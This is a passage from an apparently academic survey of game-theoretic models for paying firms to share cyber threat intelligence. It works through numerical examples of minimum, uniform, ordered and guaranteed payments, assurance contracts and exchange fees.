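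Keeping quiet is therefore worth δ − τ to the finder, and sharing is worth 0, so a firm withholds when it gains more from its rival's weakness than it loses from damage to the sector. Suppose δ is 3 and τ is 1 for each firm, and the rival's competitive loss is also 3. The finder then gains 2 by keeping quiet, and the rival loses 4 plus its direct losses. The finder's calculation is the same whatever the rival discloses, so withholding is dominant. If τ were 4, sharing would be dominant and nobody would need to pay for it.

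Both papers propose a swap as the remedy. A mediator takes each firm's list of flaws and controls what they exchange, so neither gives away its advantage for nothing. With the numbers above, each firm in a one-for-one swap gives up the 2 it would have gained by keeping quiet and saves at least 4. In effect, the mediator restores reciprocity without money. Firms also have a reason to keep looking for flaws, because they need something to trade.

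Davidson and colleagues replace the mediator with a cryptographic protocol. Two firms swap information about flaws up to an agreed total value, and the protocol keeps secret any flaws beyond that limit and any that both firms already know. Their security proof covers firms that follow the protocol but try to learn more than they should, not firms that pad their lists with invented flaws.

### Spending and sharing in larger groups

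*Economics of Cybersecurity Investment and Information Sharing* (*Systems*, 2025) models two identical firms on a platform, each choosing how much to spend on security and how much intelligence to share. Intelligence from the partner adds directly to a firm's own protection, as in the simplest version of Gordon and colleagues' model, yet the firms share without any payment. They share more and spend less when intelligence is more valuable, and do the reverse when a breach would cause larger losses.

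The firms share because each also loses money when an attacker breaches its partner, which holds some of its information. In the formula, this loss doesn't depend on how much the firm has shared, so the firm can reduce it only by helping its partner avoid a breach. That is an odd way to model a leak, but other links between firms could have a similar effect. In the simulation by Garrido-Pelaz and colleagues, an attack on a supplier harms the firms that depend on it even if they are immune to the attack themselves, so they have a selfish reason to warn the supplier.

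The *Systems* paper then extends the model to any number of firms and reports that each firm does worse as the number grows, which it attributes to free riding. The equations don't support this, because they multiply the two-firm payoff by the number of firms. Each firm still receives intelligence from one partner, so its payoff is the same on a platform of 200 as on a platform of two. In Naghizadeh and Liu's game, a newcomer makes every other member better off if it shares and has no effect on them if it withholds.

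How closely firms work together may also affect whether security spending and sharing replace or reinforce each other. *Information Security Strategies for Information-Sharing Firms Considering a Strategic Hacker* models firms whose exchange of business data gives an attacker more ways in. In this model, security spending and shared security knowledge are substitutes when the firms exchange little business data and complements when they exchange a lot. Only data from real firms could show which case is more common, and Laube and Böhme's (2017) survey of the field, *Strategic Aspects of Cyber Risk Information Sharing*, found that such data were often missing.

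Software may be able to restore reciprocity among competitors. Sharma, Agrawal and Singh (2026), in *Contribution-based Federated Learning in Cybersecurity*, model firms that jointly train a system to detect attacks without sharing their raw data. In the model, how well the system works for each firm depends partly on the quality of that firm's own contribution, which reduces free riding.

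## The smallest payments that make full sharing an equilibrium

Even with reciprocity, some firms withhold information, as F does in the six-firm network. *Paying Firms to Share Cyber Threat Intelligence* derives the smallest payments an authority could use to make it profitable for firms to share with their competitors. It also compares uniform payments, which are the same for every firm, with differentiated payments, which are set separately for each firm.

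The reciprocal model that Collins and colleagues published in 2022 is simple enough that these payments can be calculated by hand. The formulas and figures below come from adding payments to that model. It has no separate term for competition, so the payments may differ in the 2021 model.

### What each firm needs

Suppose the authority pays firm i a sum pᵢ if it shares and nothing if it withholds. The firm's payoff becomes

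Uᵢ = aᵢ × (pᵢ − cᵢ + Σ aⱼvⱼ)

If all its neighbours share, the firm gets pᵢ − cᵢ + Σ vⱼ by sharing and 0 by withholding. Full sharing is an equilibrium when the first figure is at least zero for every firm. The smallest payment that achieves this is

pᵢ = max(0, cᵢ − Σ vⱼ)

The authority pays each firm its cost of sharing minus what its neighbours' intelligence is worth to it, or nothing if that intelligence already covers the cost. In the six-firm network, with v = 1 and c = 1.5, firms A to E need no payment and F needs 1.5 − 1 = 0.5.

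A firm that receives exactly this sum breaks even, so it may or may not share. *Equilibration Analysis and Control of Coordinating Decision-Making Populations* (2022) deals with such ties by defining the minimum reward as the level above which every reward works. An authority would likewise pay slightly more than the formula gives. The examples here assume that a firm shares when it breaks even.

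A firm's payment rises one for one with its cost. *Unraveling Coordination Problems* (2023) also finds that subsidies should rise with a player's cost in a more general coordination game.

The formula is unusually simple for this kind of problem because the authority has already chosen its target, full sharing. If every other firm shares, firm i's decision depends only on its own payment, so the authority can calculate each payment separately. By contrast, *Subsidy design for better social outcomes* (2024) shows that finding the best total subsidy in general games with many players is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast on every large case.

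Under the formula, not every firm that withholds without payments needs one. Suppose F has a second neighbour, G, which has no other links. Without payments, G withholds because it has too few neighbours, and F then withholds because it has too few sharing neighbours. But F needs no payment, because when A and G both share, it receives 2 for a cost of 1.5. Paying G 0.5 is enough to support sharing by all seven firms. In the k-core procedure, only the firms that drop out in the first round need payments. The rest drop out because they lose partners, and are willing to share if those partners do.

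But payments that sustain full sharing may not be enough to reach it. If only A to E are sharing, G would lose 1 by joining before F, even with its payment, and F would lose 0.5 by joining before G. The authority could pay F 0.5 to join first and then pay G 0.5. Once G joins, F no longer needs its payment. *Incentive-Based Control of Asynchronous Best-Response Dynamics on Binary Decision Networks* proposes a rule for choosing whom to pay, based on how many other firms would follow each firm's switch per unit of money spent. In simulations on a wide range of networks, the rule came close to the cheapest possible set of payments.

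### Whether the payment is worth making

F's sharing adds 0.5 to the firms' total payoff, because its link with A is worth 2 to the pair and sharing costs F 1.5. The payment cancels out of this total, because F gains what the authority spends. *Subsidy design* counts subsidies in the same way, adding them to the cost to society on the grounds that they could come from taxes on the players.

A would gain 1, enough to pay F the 0.5 itself, but firms in this model cannot pay one another.

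Payments can be worth far more when one firm's withdrawal would lead others to withdraw. In the earlier ring of ten firms with costs of 1.5, sharing ended altogether when one firm's cost rose above 2. If that cost rises to 2.5, paying the firm 0.5 keeps all ten sharing. Together they then receive intelligence worth 20 at a cost of 16, so the payment preserves a total payoff of 4.

### Paying every firm the same sum

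A uniform payment has to be large enough for the firm that needs the most. In the six-firm network, that means paying each firm 0.5, for a total of 3, while differentiated payments total only 0.5. The extra 2.5 goes to five firms that would share without it.

Payments are transfers, so the 2.5 is not necessarily wasted, but raising money usually has a cost of its own. If collecting a sum in tax wastes a further 20% of it, the differentiated scheme wastes 0.1 and the uniform scheme wastes 0.6. The uniform scheme would then do more harm than good, because F's sharing adds only 0.5.

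*Paying Firms* shows formally that being able to pay firms different amounts is most valuable when their positions in the network differ greatly. In the reciprocal model with equal costs, a uniform payment gives a firm v too much for each neighbour it has beyond the least connected firm's number, up to the whole payment. On a ring, all firms have the same number of neighbours, so paying them different amounts saves nothing. The table compares three networks of ten firms, again with v = 1 and c = 1.5.

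| Network | Total of differentiated payments | Total of uniform payments |
|---|---|---|
| Ring | 0 | 0 |
| Star: one firm linked to nine others, which have no other links | 4.5 | 5 |
| Nine firms all linked to one another, and a tenth linked to one of them | 0.5 | 5 |

Setting a separate payment for each firm, rather than a uniform one, saves 10% in the second network (the star) and 90% in the third, although in both networks one firm differs from the other nine. In the star, nearly every firm needs the payment, so a uniform scheme overpays only the firm at the centre. In the third network, the uniform payment must be large enough for a single poorly connected firm, so it overpays the other nine. An authority deciding whether to set separate payments should therefore consider how many firms would share without a payment.

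Differences in cost have the same effect as differences in degree. In the ring where one firm's cost has risen to 2.5, a uniform scheme would pay every firm 0.5, for a total of 5, although only that one firm needs the payment.

Competition could change which firms need the largest payments. Suppose a firm loses r in business for each neighbour it helps, so each sharing neighbour is worth only v − r to it. If r is 0.5, F's minimum doubles to 1 and the others still need nothing. If r is 1.2, it exceeds v, so every extra neighbour makes sharing less attractive. A, the best connected firm, then needs 2.5 while F needs 1.7, so a scheme that directed money to isolated firms would pay the wrong ones.

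### An offer that falls just short

Now suppose all ten firms in the ring have a cost of 3, and v is still 1. Each firm receives 2 from its neighbours, so it needs a payment of 1, and the authority must offer 10 in total. With that offer, full sharing is an equilibrium, but so is no sharing.

If the authority instead offers each firm 0.99, a firm with two sharing neighbours gets 0.99 + 2 − 3 = −0.01 from sharing, and a firm with fewer gets even less. Withholding is then a dominant choice, so cutting the offer by 1% leaves only one equilibrium, in which no firm shares.

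*Paying Firms* proves that if an authority offers every firm less than the minimum payment, the only equilibrium can be one in which no firm shares. In the reciprocal model, the following argument works on any network. The minimum payment is calculated assuming that all of a firm's neighbours share, which is the best case for the firm. A firm offered less would lose by sharing even then, so it would lose whatever its neighbours did.

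The result applies only when the authority underpays every firm. In the six-firm network, the minimum payment for firms A to E is zero, so the authority cannot underpay them. If F receives 0.4 instead of its minimum of 0.5, F withholds its information and the other five firms keep sharing theirs.

If the authority underpays even one firm on the ring, all ten stop sharing, just as they would if it underpaid all of them. Suppose nine firms are offered 1 and the tenth is offered 0.9. The tenth withholds, so each of its neighbours would get 1 + 1 − 3 = −1 by sharing. They withhold too, and so on around the ring, as before. The authority also can't save money by leaving the tenth firm out. The other nine would then form a chain, in which the two end firms have one partner each and need 2, while the seven in the middle need 1 each. The total is 11, compared with 10 for the full ring.

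In this example, the firms are better off not sharing. Each spends 3 to receive 2, so together they lose 10, which is the amount the authority pays them. The same is true of any network in which every firm needs a payment, because in this model a firm's minimum payment equals the loss it would make by sharing. The collapse of sharing after a low offer is therefore a loss only if sharing benefits people outside the network, such as customers whose data attackers would otherwise steal. The authority should pay the full amount if each firm's sharing is worth more than 1 to such people, and nothing if it is worth less.

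### What the authority has to know

To apply the formula, the authority needs to know each firm's cost, the value of each neighbour's intelligence, and which firms are linked. The 2024 survey by Collins and colleagues finds that game models of security generally assume more knowledge than anyone has in practice. It distinguishes between using an equilibrium to predict where players will settle and using one to prescribe what somebody should do. Prescribing requires somebody to calculate the equilibrium from a full description of the game, while prediction doesn't require any player to calculate it. An authority setting payments is prescribing, so it needs that full description.

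The survey criticizes models of sharing less than models of attackers. It accepts that firms can know their potential partners and those partners' choices, since nobody is trying to hide. It objects to how the models handle payoffs, calling estimates of how other firms value a situation inherently uncertain, and recommends testing a model against a whole class of possible payoffs. It also suggests a scoring system for threat intelligence modelled on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, in which experts rate how serious a software flaw is and how easily an attacker could exploit it.

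Market prices might provide another rough estimate of v. Reittinger and colleagues note that commercial threat intelligence is expensive and that sharing can reduce what firms spend on it. If a neighbour's reports would let a firm cancel a subscription, the subscription's price gives some idea of v. This method would not work for intelligence that no vendor sells, which may well be the most valuable kind.

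Uniform payments require less information because the authority needs to know only the largest gap between cost and benefit, though finding that gap still takes data on the firms that might have it. Riehl, Ramazi and Cao (2017), in *Control of Asynchronous Imitation Dynamics on Networks*, compute the best uniform reward by binary search, repeatedly testing the midpoint of the possible range and discarding the half that cannot contain the answer. The search is fast, but each test is a simulation that uses every player's payoffs and links.

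The authority must also know how firms make decisions. Riehl and colleagues study players who copy whichever neighbour earns the most. If F behaved like this, it would need no payment. It would copy A, which earns 2.5 by sharing, and would keep sharing even while losing 0.5, because A would still be earning more. A small firm might well follow a larger one's security policy for a time, but it seems unlikely to do so indefinitely at a loss. *Equilibration Analysis* makes the general point that whether a sufficient uniform reward exists depends on the players' decision rule and starting point.

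### When only the firm knows its cost

Firms know their own costs better than an authority does, and the formula gives them a reason to exaggerate. If F reports a cost of 2 instead of its true cost of 1.5, its payment rises from 0.5 to 1. A could report a cost of 6 and be entitled to 1, even though it would share without payment. The authority could audit the bills for software and staff, but it would struggle to check a firm's estimate of its losses from a leak.

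Suppose instead that the authority ignores F's report and makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. It knows only that F's cost is equally likely to be 1.2 or 1.8, so F needs a payment of either 0.2 or 0.8. The table shows the average results.

| Offer to F | When F shares | Average spending | Average gain to A | A's gain minus spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly what F needs (cost known) | Always | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
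| 0.8 | Always | 0.8 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 0.2 | Only if its cost is 1.2 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

To be sure that F shares, the authority must offer 0.8 every time. This raises its average payment by 60%, from 0.5 to 0.8. The extra money goes to F when its cost is low, because F knows its cost and the authority does not.

An authority that counts only A's gain and its own spending does better by offering 0.2 and accepting that F will refuse half the time. This is a poor result for the network, because the link is worth 2, which is more than either of F's possible costs of sharing. An authority that also counts F's profit would offer 0.8.

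Suppose each firm on the ring has a cost of either 2.7 or 3.3, independently and with equal probability. If the authority knew the costs, it would pay 10 in total on average. Without that knowledge, it must offer each firm 1.3, or 13 in total, to support full sharing in every case. An offer of 0.7 would be enough for the low-cost firms, but a single high-cost firm would withhold and sharing would unravel. With the lower offer, full sharing could survive only if all ten firms had low costs, which has a probability of 1 in 1,024.

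An authority that wants every firm to share can't use competition to bring down exaggerated claims, as it normally could, because it can't buy only from the lowest bidders and turn the others away. On the ring, each firm is in a particularly strong position because all the sharing depends on that firm.

### Who ends up better off

Differentiated payments may also look unfair, and members of an industry association might well object to them. In the six-firm network, the only payment goes to F, which has the fewest links and the least intelligence to receive, while A, whose reports help five other firms, gets nothing.

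In this model, any firm that receives its minimum payment ends up with exactly zero, so paid firms are never better off than unpaid ones. F breaks even with its payment, while A, which receives none, goes from 2.5 to 3.5 because F has joined. Paying every firm the same amount widens the gap between them, leaving A with 4 and F still with 0. *Unraveling Coordination Problems* likewise finds that the best subsidies need not leave players with equal payoffs.

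A more serious problem is that the formula pays firms more for having high sharing costs and few neighbours. If F buys software that cuts its sharing cost from 1.5 to 1.2, its payment falls from 0.5 to 0.2, so F gains nothing from the purchase. If F gains a second neighbour whose intelligence is worth 1, it loses the whole payment. F is still 0.5 better off than before, but it would be 1 better off if it hid the new link from the authority and kept the payment.

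The authority could reduce these problems by setting payments in broad tiers, based on things a firm cannot easily change or hide, such as its size or industry. F would then keep the savings from its new software. The authority would overpay some firms in each tier, but fewer than under a uniform scheme, and it could publish the rule and apply it to everyone.

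## Payments that rule out the no-sharing equilibrium

F will share for the minimum payment of 0.5 only if A shares. If nobody else shares, F would get 0.5 − 1.5 = −1 by sharing, so it doesn't. A to E are offered no payment, and each would lose 1.5 by sharing alone. Full sharing and no sharing are therefore both equilibria under this payment.

In economics, a scheme achieves partial implementation if it makes the desired outcome an equilibrium, and unique implementation if it makes that outcome the only equilibrium. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (Novikov, 2026) describes a similar distinction in Russian control theory, where a scheme is rated by either the best or the worst outcome of the resulting game. The worst outcome is a real danger. *Contracting with Heterogeneous Externalities* (Bernstein and Winter, 2010) cites experiments by Brandts and Cooper in which even small groups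 got stuck in the worst outcome because members doubted that others would take part.

### Why identical firms may receive different payments

Segal (2003), in *Coordination and discrimination in contracting with externalities*, studies a principal who offers contracts to several agents, each of whom cares what the others accept. For information sharing, the authority is the principal and the firms are the agents. The principal cannot steer the agents to the equilibrium it prefers or offer them different contracts. These restrictions reduce total trade if agents are keener to trade when others trade more, but have little or no effect if agents are less keen when others trade more. The first case applies to firms that share reciprocally, because each extra sharing neighbour makes sharing more attractive.

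An example in Halac's *Contracting for Coordination* (2024) fits two linked firms with a sharing cost of 2 and intelligence worth 1. Each firm loses 1 if both share and 2 if it shares alone. Paying each firm 1 makes sharing by both an equilibrium, at a total of 2, but no sharing is also an equilibrium, because a firm that shares alone still loses 1. To rule out no sharing, the authority must pay one firm 2, so that it shares whatever the other does. The other firm then expects the first to share and needs only 1. The total is 3, whereas paying both firms 2 would cost 4. The cheapest scheme must therefore pay one firm more than the other, even though the firms are identical and either could receive the larger payment.

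Winter (2003), in *Incentives and Discrimination*, reaches a similar result for a team whose members' efforts determine the chance that a project succeeds. The cheapest scheme pays every member a different amount, even if they are identical, exactly when returns are increasing, meaning that each extra member's effort adds more than the last. Negligible differences between members can also cause large differences in pay.

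Bernstein and Winter let each agent value the others' participation differently. They prove that the cheapest way to make full participation the only equilibrium is "divide and conquer", in which the principal puts the agents in an order and pays each one just enough that it would join even if only the agents before it did. To find the best order, they compare agents in pairs. If j values i's participation more than i values j's, i should come before j, because the principal then saves the larger of the two values on j's payment. When these comparisons form a cycle, no order satisfies them all, so the principal chooses the one whose violations add the least to total payments.

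Shopping malls follow a similar pattern. In data on American malls cited by Bernstein and Winter, the large "anchor" stores that attract most customers occupy over 58% of the space but pay only 10% of the rent.

### The six firms in order

Suppose the authority puts the six firms in the order A, B, C, D, E, F. With v = 1 and c = 1.5 as before, A must be willing to share even if no other firm does, so it needs a payment of just over 1.5. B can count on A and needs just over 0.5. C can count on A and B, whose intelligence is worth 2, so it needs no payment. D and E need none either. F can count on A and needs just over 0.5. The payments total just over 2.5.

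Having no firm share is no longer an equilibrium, because A would share even if no other firm did. Once A shares, sharing is best for B and F, and once they share, it is best for C, D and E, so full sharing is the only equilibrium. To get the same result with a uniform payment, the authority would have to offer each firm just over 1.5, or just over 9 in total, because no firm would share alone for less.

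B, C, D and E have identical costs and positions, yet B receives 0.5 and the others receive nothing. If C's cost were 1.49 instead of 1.5, every cheapest scheme would pay C, which illustrates Winter's point about negligible differences.

The order also affects the total. If F and B come first, neither has an earlier neighbour, so each needs a payment of 1.5. If C comes next, it needs 0.5, and the total rises to 3.5. When some firms' intelligence is worth more, those firms should generally come early. If A's intelligence were worth 2 to each neighbour, paying A alone just over 1.5 would be enough, because everyone else would then gain by joining. Starting with B would raise the total to 2.

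The ordered scheme costs 2 more than F's minimum payment. If raising money wastes 20% of it, the extra waste is 0.4. Moving from no sharing to full sharing adds 13 to the firms' total payoff, so the extra spending is worthwhile if the chance that the firms would otherwise stay at no sharing is more than about 3%. Once all six firms are sharing, the authority could stop paying A and B, because the others' intelligence would still cover their costs. But if it announced this in advance, A might worry about having no partners when its payment ended.

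The savings depend on reciprocity. In an extension, Bernstein and Winter allow agents who stay out to receive part of the benefit. Suppose a firm that withholds still receives half of its neighbours' intelligence, perhaps because someone forwards the warnings. Each earlier neighbour then reduces a firm's payment by only 0.5, and the total payment under the cheapest order is just over 4. If a withholding firm receives everything, the order makes no difference and the total is just over 9, as in the free-riding model.

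### What the firms must know about one another

B's payment is enough only if B knows that A will share, so the authority has to make its offer to A public. Miklós-Thal and Shaffer (2017), in *Private contracting with externalities*, find that divide-and-conquer offers cannot arise in equilibrium when offers are private and agents hold passive beliefs. An agent with passive beliefs who receives an unexpected offer does not change its beliefs about the offers to others.

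Secrecy can help if the principal designs the scheme around it. Halac (2020) studies team bonuses in which each member knows only their own bonus and the probabilities of different rankings. Identical members then receive identical bonuses, unlike in Winter's result for public contracts. A scheme like this might avoid complaints from C, D and E that B is paid and they are not, but it would be harder to explain to an industry association.

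Ordered payments also require firms to follow a chain of reasoning. Unless C can watch the others join, it must work out that A will share and that B will expect this and share too. The authority can pay more to shorten the chain. If every firm must either share regardless of the others or rely only on firms that share regardless, the cheapest scheme pays A and B 1.5 each and F 0.5, for a total of 3.5. If no firm can rely on another, the total is 9.

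Cordasco, Gargano and colleagues study a closely related problem in *Time-Bounded Influence Diffusion with Incentives* (2018), which concerns social networks where people adopt a behaviour once enough of their neighbours have. They look for the smallest total incentives that spread the behaviour to everyone within a set number of rounds. Even a good approximation is hard to compute for general networks, but they give fast methods for paths, trees and networks in which everyone is linked to everyone else.

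*Optimizing Spread of Influence in Weighted Social Networks via Partial Incentives* (2015) offers a practical method without a time limit. The method removes people from the network one at a time, and whenever someone has fewer remaining neighbours than they need, it increases that person's incentive to cover the gap. It resembles the earlier k-core procedure, except that it pays poorly connected members instead of dropping them.

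The authority may be unable to pay some firms, for example because they are abroad. *Contracting against Non-contractible Outsider* (2025) studies what happens when the principal cannot reward every relevant action, which it notes earlier work assumes is possible. This limit may matter little in a densely linked group. If the authority could not pay A, it could pay B 1.5 and C 0.5, and A would then join unpaid. F would still need 0.5, so the total would still be 2.5.

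### When firms sometimes make mistakes

Ordered payments guard against the worst equilibrium, which firms may not always reach. In *Weight-ranked divide-and-conquer contracts*, Chan (2025) considers many rules for predicting which equilibrium agents will reach, and shows that ordered contracts are optimal under any rule at least as pessimistic as choosing the equilibrium with the highest potential. In Chan's network model, the best order depends on how much agents value their links relative to how much they matter to their neighbours, not on their position in the network.

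Chan's principal can charge agents as well as pay them. The authority in the six-firm example can only pay, so a firm's position does affect the authority's costs. The scheme can be much cheaper if we assume that the firms reach the equilibrium with the highest potential, as log-linear learning predicts when mistakes become rare. Without payments, the potential is highest when A to E share, and it falls by 0.5 if F joins them. A payment to F adds its full amount to the potential of every state in which F shares. Paying F just over 0.5 therefore gives full sharing the highest potential, and in the long run all six firms share nearly all the time.

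The long-run condition published by Collins and colleagues, v > 2cᵢ/degree, requires a larger payment. If we treat a payment of p as a reduction in F's cost, the condition becomes 1 > 2 × (1.5 − p), so p must be above 1. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and a payment of 0.5 is enough here.

Even so, F would in practice need more than "just over 0.5" to share reliably. With a payment of 0.6, F gains only 0.1 by sharing, so at a temperature of 0.1 it still withholds about 27% of the time when A is sharing. A payment of 0.8 reduces this to about 5%. Paying F also does little to shorten the long wait for sharing to begin, because A to E must still make the same mistakes that lower their own payoffs. Ordered payments avoid this wait because firms that choose their best responses reach full sharing from any starting point.

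### A guarantee that costs little once everyone shares

Under the ordered scheme, A keeps receiving 1.5 after its neighbours have joined, although it no longer needs the money. The authority could instead promise to make up whatever a sharing firm's neighbours fail to supply. It would pay each firm that shares

pᵢ = max(0, cᵢ + ε − Σ aⱼvⱼ)

where ε is a small profit, such as 0.01, and the sum is the value of the intelligence from neighbours that share. A firm that shares alone receives 1.51. With one sharing neighbour it receives 0.51, and with two or more it receives nothing. A firm that shares therefore always gains at least 0.01, while a firm that withholds gets 0, so sharing is dominant. Once all six share, A to E receive no payment and F receives 0.51.

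The table compares the four schemes, leaving out the small extra sums that break ties. The last column shows the most the authority could have to pay, whatever the firms choose.

| Scheme | Is no sharing still an equilibrium? | Total paid when all six share | Largest possible total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum payment to F | Yes | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Ordered payments to A, B and F | No | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Uniform payments | No | 9 | 9 |
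| Guarantee to every firm | No | 0.5 | 3 |

The idea is well known in contract theory. Bernstein and Winter describe a contract that pays an agent the full cost of joining if anyone else stays out, and a smaller sum if everyone joins. Segal's *Contracting with Externalities* (1999) shows that a principal can achieve an efficient outcome if its trade with each agent can depend on messages from the others.

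Such contracts seem to be rare in practice. Bernstein and Winter report no sign of them in data on more than 2,500 stores in 35 American malls, although malls seem a natural place for them. They suggest that the contracts may be too complex, especially when participants join at different times and stay for years. An authority with one published formula might handle this complexity more easily than a landlord negotiating separate leases, but it would still have to track every firm's neighbours.

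### Tabarrok's dominant assurance contracts

In *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts*, Tabarrok (1998) uses a similar promise to raise money for public goods. An entrepreneur asks a group of people to sign a contract. If enough sign, each signer pays a set price and the entrepreneur provides the good. If too few sign, the signers pay nothing and the entrepreneur gives each of them a bonus.

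Suppose the good is worth $100 to each person, the price is $80, the bonus is $5, and the project goes ahead only if everyone signs. If all the others sign, a person gains $20 by signing and nothing by refusing, because a single refusal stops the project. If someone else refuses, a person who signs still gets the $5 bonus, while refusing again brings nothing. Signing is therefore the dominant strategy, so everyone signs and the entrepreneur never pays the bonus. An ordinary assurance contract, which has no bonus, also has an equilibrium in which nobody signs.

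Tabarrok requires everyone to sign because people could otherwise enjoy the good without paying. When the entrepreneur can exclude those who don't sign, signing is a dominant strategy however many signatures the contract requires. Reciprocal sharing also excludes those who don't take part, since a firm that withholds receives nothing, so the guarantee can apply to each firm separately. If E refused to take part, A to D would still have three partners each and could keep sharing without payment.

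Tabarrok's bonus can be tiny because signers spend nothing if the project fails. Under the sharing guarantee, a firm may have spent 1.5 before it finds out that its neighbours are withholding. The authority could reduce this risk by collecting pledges first. Firms A to E could promise to start sharing only if all five sign, and the authority would pay each signer 0.01 if any firm refused, so it would owe at most 0.04. Once all five were sharing, each would lose by stopping, so the pledge would need little enforcement. But one refusal would prevent all five from starting.

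Cato Unbound's *Making Markets Work Better* (2017) cites an experiment by Cason and Zubrickas in which these contracts increased the provision of public goods. They work less well when the entrepreneur doesn't know how much people value the good. In one of Tabarrok's examples, values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the good costs nothing to produce. An entrepreneur who maximises profit then provides it only about half the time. A forum post, *scaling laws for dominant assurance contracts*, argues that this kind of uncertainty usually prevents the contracts from raising much money. The sharing guarantee has the same weakness. If the authority underestimates a firm's cost by more than ε, sharing is no longer that firm's dominant strategy.

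### Whether the guarantee would hold up

With ordered payments, the authority has to check only that A, B and F share. With the guarantee, it has to know which of each firm's neighbours are sharing and what their intelligence is worth. This conflicts with the anonymity that some security professionals want, unless the authority can see identities that it hides from the other members.

Neighbours might also collude to collect the payments by pretending to withhold. They would gain nothing by actually withholding, because the payment only replaces intelligence that a firm has lost, and the firm that withholds gives up its own profit. If the authority relied on firms to report what they received, all six could share fully, claim to have received nothing and collect 1.5 each, for a total of 9. If it monitored an official portal instead, B and F could share there while the others sent their reports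 by private email. The authority would owe B and F a total of 3, which the six could divide among themselves. Ordered payments avoid this problem because they do not depend on what a firm's neighbours do.

Firms must also believe that the authority can pay what it promises. Tabarrok assumes that signers can enforce the contract, and compares the unpaid bonus to a promise to repay bank depositors in full, which can prevent the run that would make it necessary. An authority with only 0.5 could fund the guarantee when all six firms share, but it would owe 3 if only B and F shared. In the earlier ring of ten firms with costs of 3, the guarantee costs about 10 when everyone shares but about 15 if only every other firm does, so the authority needs access to about 50% more than it expects to spend.

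## Who funds the payments, and whether firms stay in

Payments can come from a firm's neighbour instead of an authority. In the six-firm network, F needs 0.5 and A gains 1, so any payment from A to F between those amounts leaves neither worse off. Such a deal has budget balance, meaning it pays out no more than it collects from its members. It also has voluntary participation, because every firm is at least as well off inside the scheme as outside it.

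### Payments between neighbours

Firms that fund one another can only redistribute what they gain from sharing. In the star of ten firms, the central firm gains 7.5 when everyone shares and the other nine need payments totaling 4.5, so it could pay them all and keep 3. In the ring where every firm has a cost of 3, no firm has a gain to redistribute, so the full 10 in payments must come from outside.

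Even when firms have enough money to fund the payments, they may disagree about who should pay. In the earlier ring where one firm's cost rises to 2.5, its two neighbours could each afford half of the 0.5 it needs, but each would prefer the other to pay all of it. The other seven firms also depend on the arrangement but do not deal directly with the firm that needs the money.

Without reciprocity, this disagreement is worse. B's report costs 1.5 to produce and is worth 1 to each of its four neighbours, so no neighbour would pay for it alone. Two could split the cost, but each would rather leave that to the others, which means firms free ride on payments instead of reports.

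Gopalakrishnan and Sankaranarayanan (2022), in *Cooperative Security Against Interdependent Risks*, study when agreements between direct partners are enough. Their model covers security investment, not threat intelligence. A firm can remove the risks in its own operations and guard each link through which a partner's weaknesses might reach it. It doesn't need to guard a link if the partner has removed its own risks, so helping to pay for the partner's improvements may cost less than guarding the link.

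The agreeable allocation is a proposed way of dividing the costs that pairs of direct partners can always carry out between themselves. However, it does not exist for every network. When all firms face the same costs, it exists if and only if the network has no sufficiently dense clusters of connected firms.

An example suggests why density is a problem. Suppose removing a firm's own risks costs 1, guarding each link costs 1, and an unprotected firm expects to lose 3.5. For a firm with four partners, protection costs 5, so it accepts the loss. If one partner removes its risks, protection still costs 4, which is more than the expected loss. The firm benefits only when a second partner does the same and the cost falls to 3. An agreement with one partner is therefore worth nothing to the firm unless another partner also acts. Dense clusters make pairwise funding of security harder, although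 in the reciprocal sharing model they make payments less necessary. Gopalakrishnan and Sankaranarayanan also find that a suitable division is more likely to exist if firms can make agreements with their partners' partners.

### An exchange that changes its fee

*An Evolutionary Game-Theoretic Framework for Cyber-threat Information Sharing* (Tosh, Sengupta and colleagues, 2015) models a central exchange that charges firms a participation fee and can also pay them to join. Firms meet in pairs, and each has the payoffs below.

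| | Other firm participates | Other firm stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Firm participates | Sb − x − c | b − x − c |
| Firm stays out | b | b |

Here b is what a firm gains from its own security investment, and S, which is greater than 1, multiplies that gain when both firms share. Sharing costs a firm x, and the exchange charges it a fee c, which is negative when the exchange pays the firm.

Firms gradually move towards whichever choice is doing better. If a fraction α of them participate, joining is worthwhile when α is greater than (x + c)/((S − 1)b). An outcome is evolutionarily stable if a small group that tries something else does worse. At moderate fees, full participation and no participation are both stable, and firms move towards full participation if α starts above the threshold and towards none if it starts below. If the fee is too high, only no participation is stable. If the exchange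 pays each firm more than x, only full participation is stable.

Tosh and colleagues simulate 100 firms over 500 rounds, usually starting with 65% sharing. They set S at 2 and define b as a × log(1 + I), with an investment I of 5. If a is 1 and the logarithm is natural, b is about 1.79. The table shows what the formula implies with these values and a sharing cost of 0.5.

| Fee | Participation needed before joining is worthwhile | Revenue per round if all 100 firms participate |
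|---|---|---|
| −0.51 (a payment) | None | −51 |
| 0.4 | 50% | 40 |
| 1.2 | 95% | 120 |
| 1.3 | Joining is never worthwhile | 0 |

If 65% of firms share at the start, participation grows only if the fee is below about 0.66. Tosh and colleagues therefore recommend that an exchange pay firms to join at first and start charging once participation has passed the threshold. Paying 51 firms 0.51 each costs about 26 a round, and a later fee of 0.4 from all 100 firms would more than recover this. *Market Based Models for CYBersecurity information EXchange (CYBEX)* (Tosh, 2016) develops this approach into an algorithm that adjusts the fee as the number of participants changes.

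A high fee makes the exchange fragile. At a fee of 1.2, the exchange earns three times as much as at 0.4, but if six firms leave, the rest will follow. To last, an exchange should charge well below the most its members would pay.

*Cyber-Investment and Cyber-Information Exchange Decision Modeling*, by Tosh, Molloy and colleagues, presents a related model in which an exchange rewards firms for how much they share. The reward for each unit of information falls as other firms share more, so that the exchange can eventually stop supporting them. For ten firms with one unit each, the reward rate for a firm that shares everything is about 0.2 when the other nine also share everything and about 11 when they share a tenth of theirs. The rate rises without limit as the others' sharing approaches zero, so an exchange using this formula would need a cap or an outside backer.

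The 2015 model also treats joining and sharing as a single choice. In practice, a firm could pay the fee, read everyone else's reports and send none of its own.

### Insurance for members

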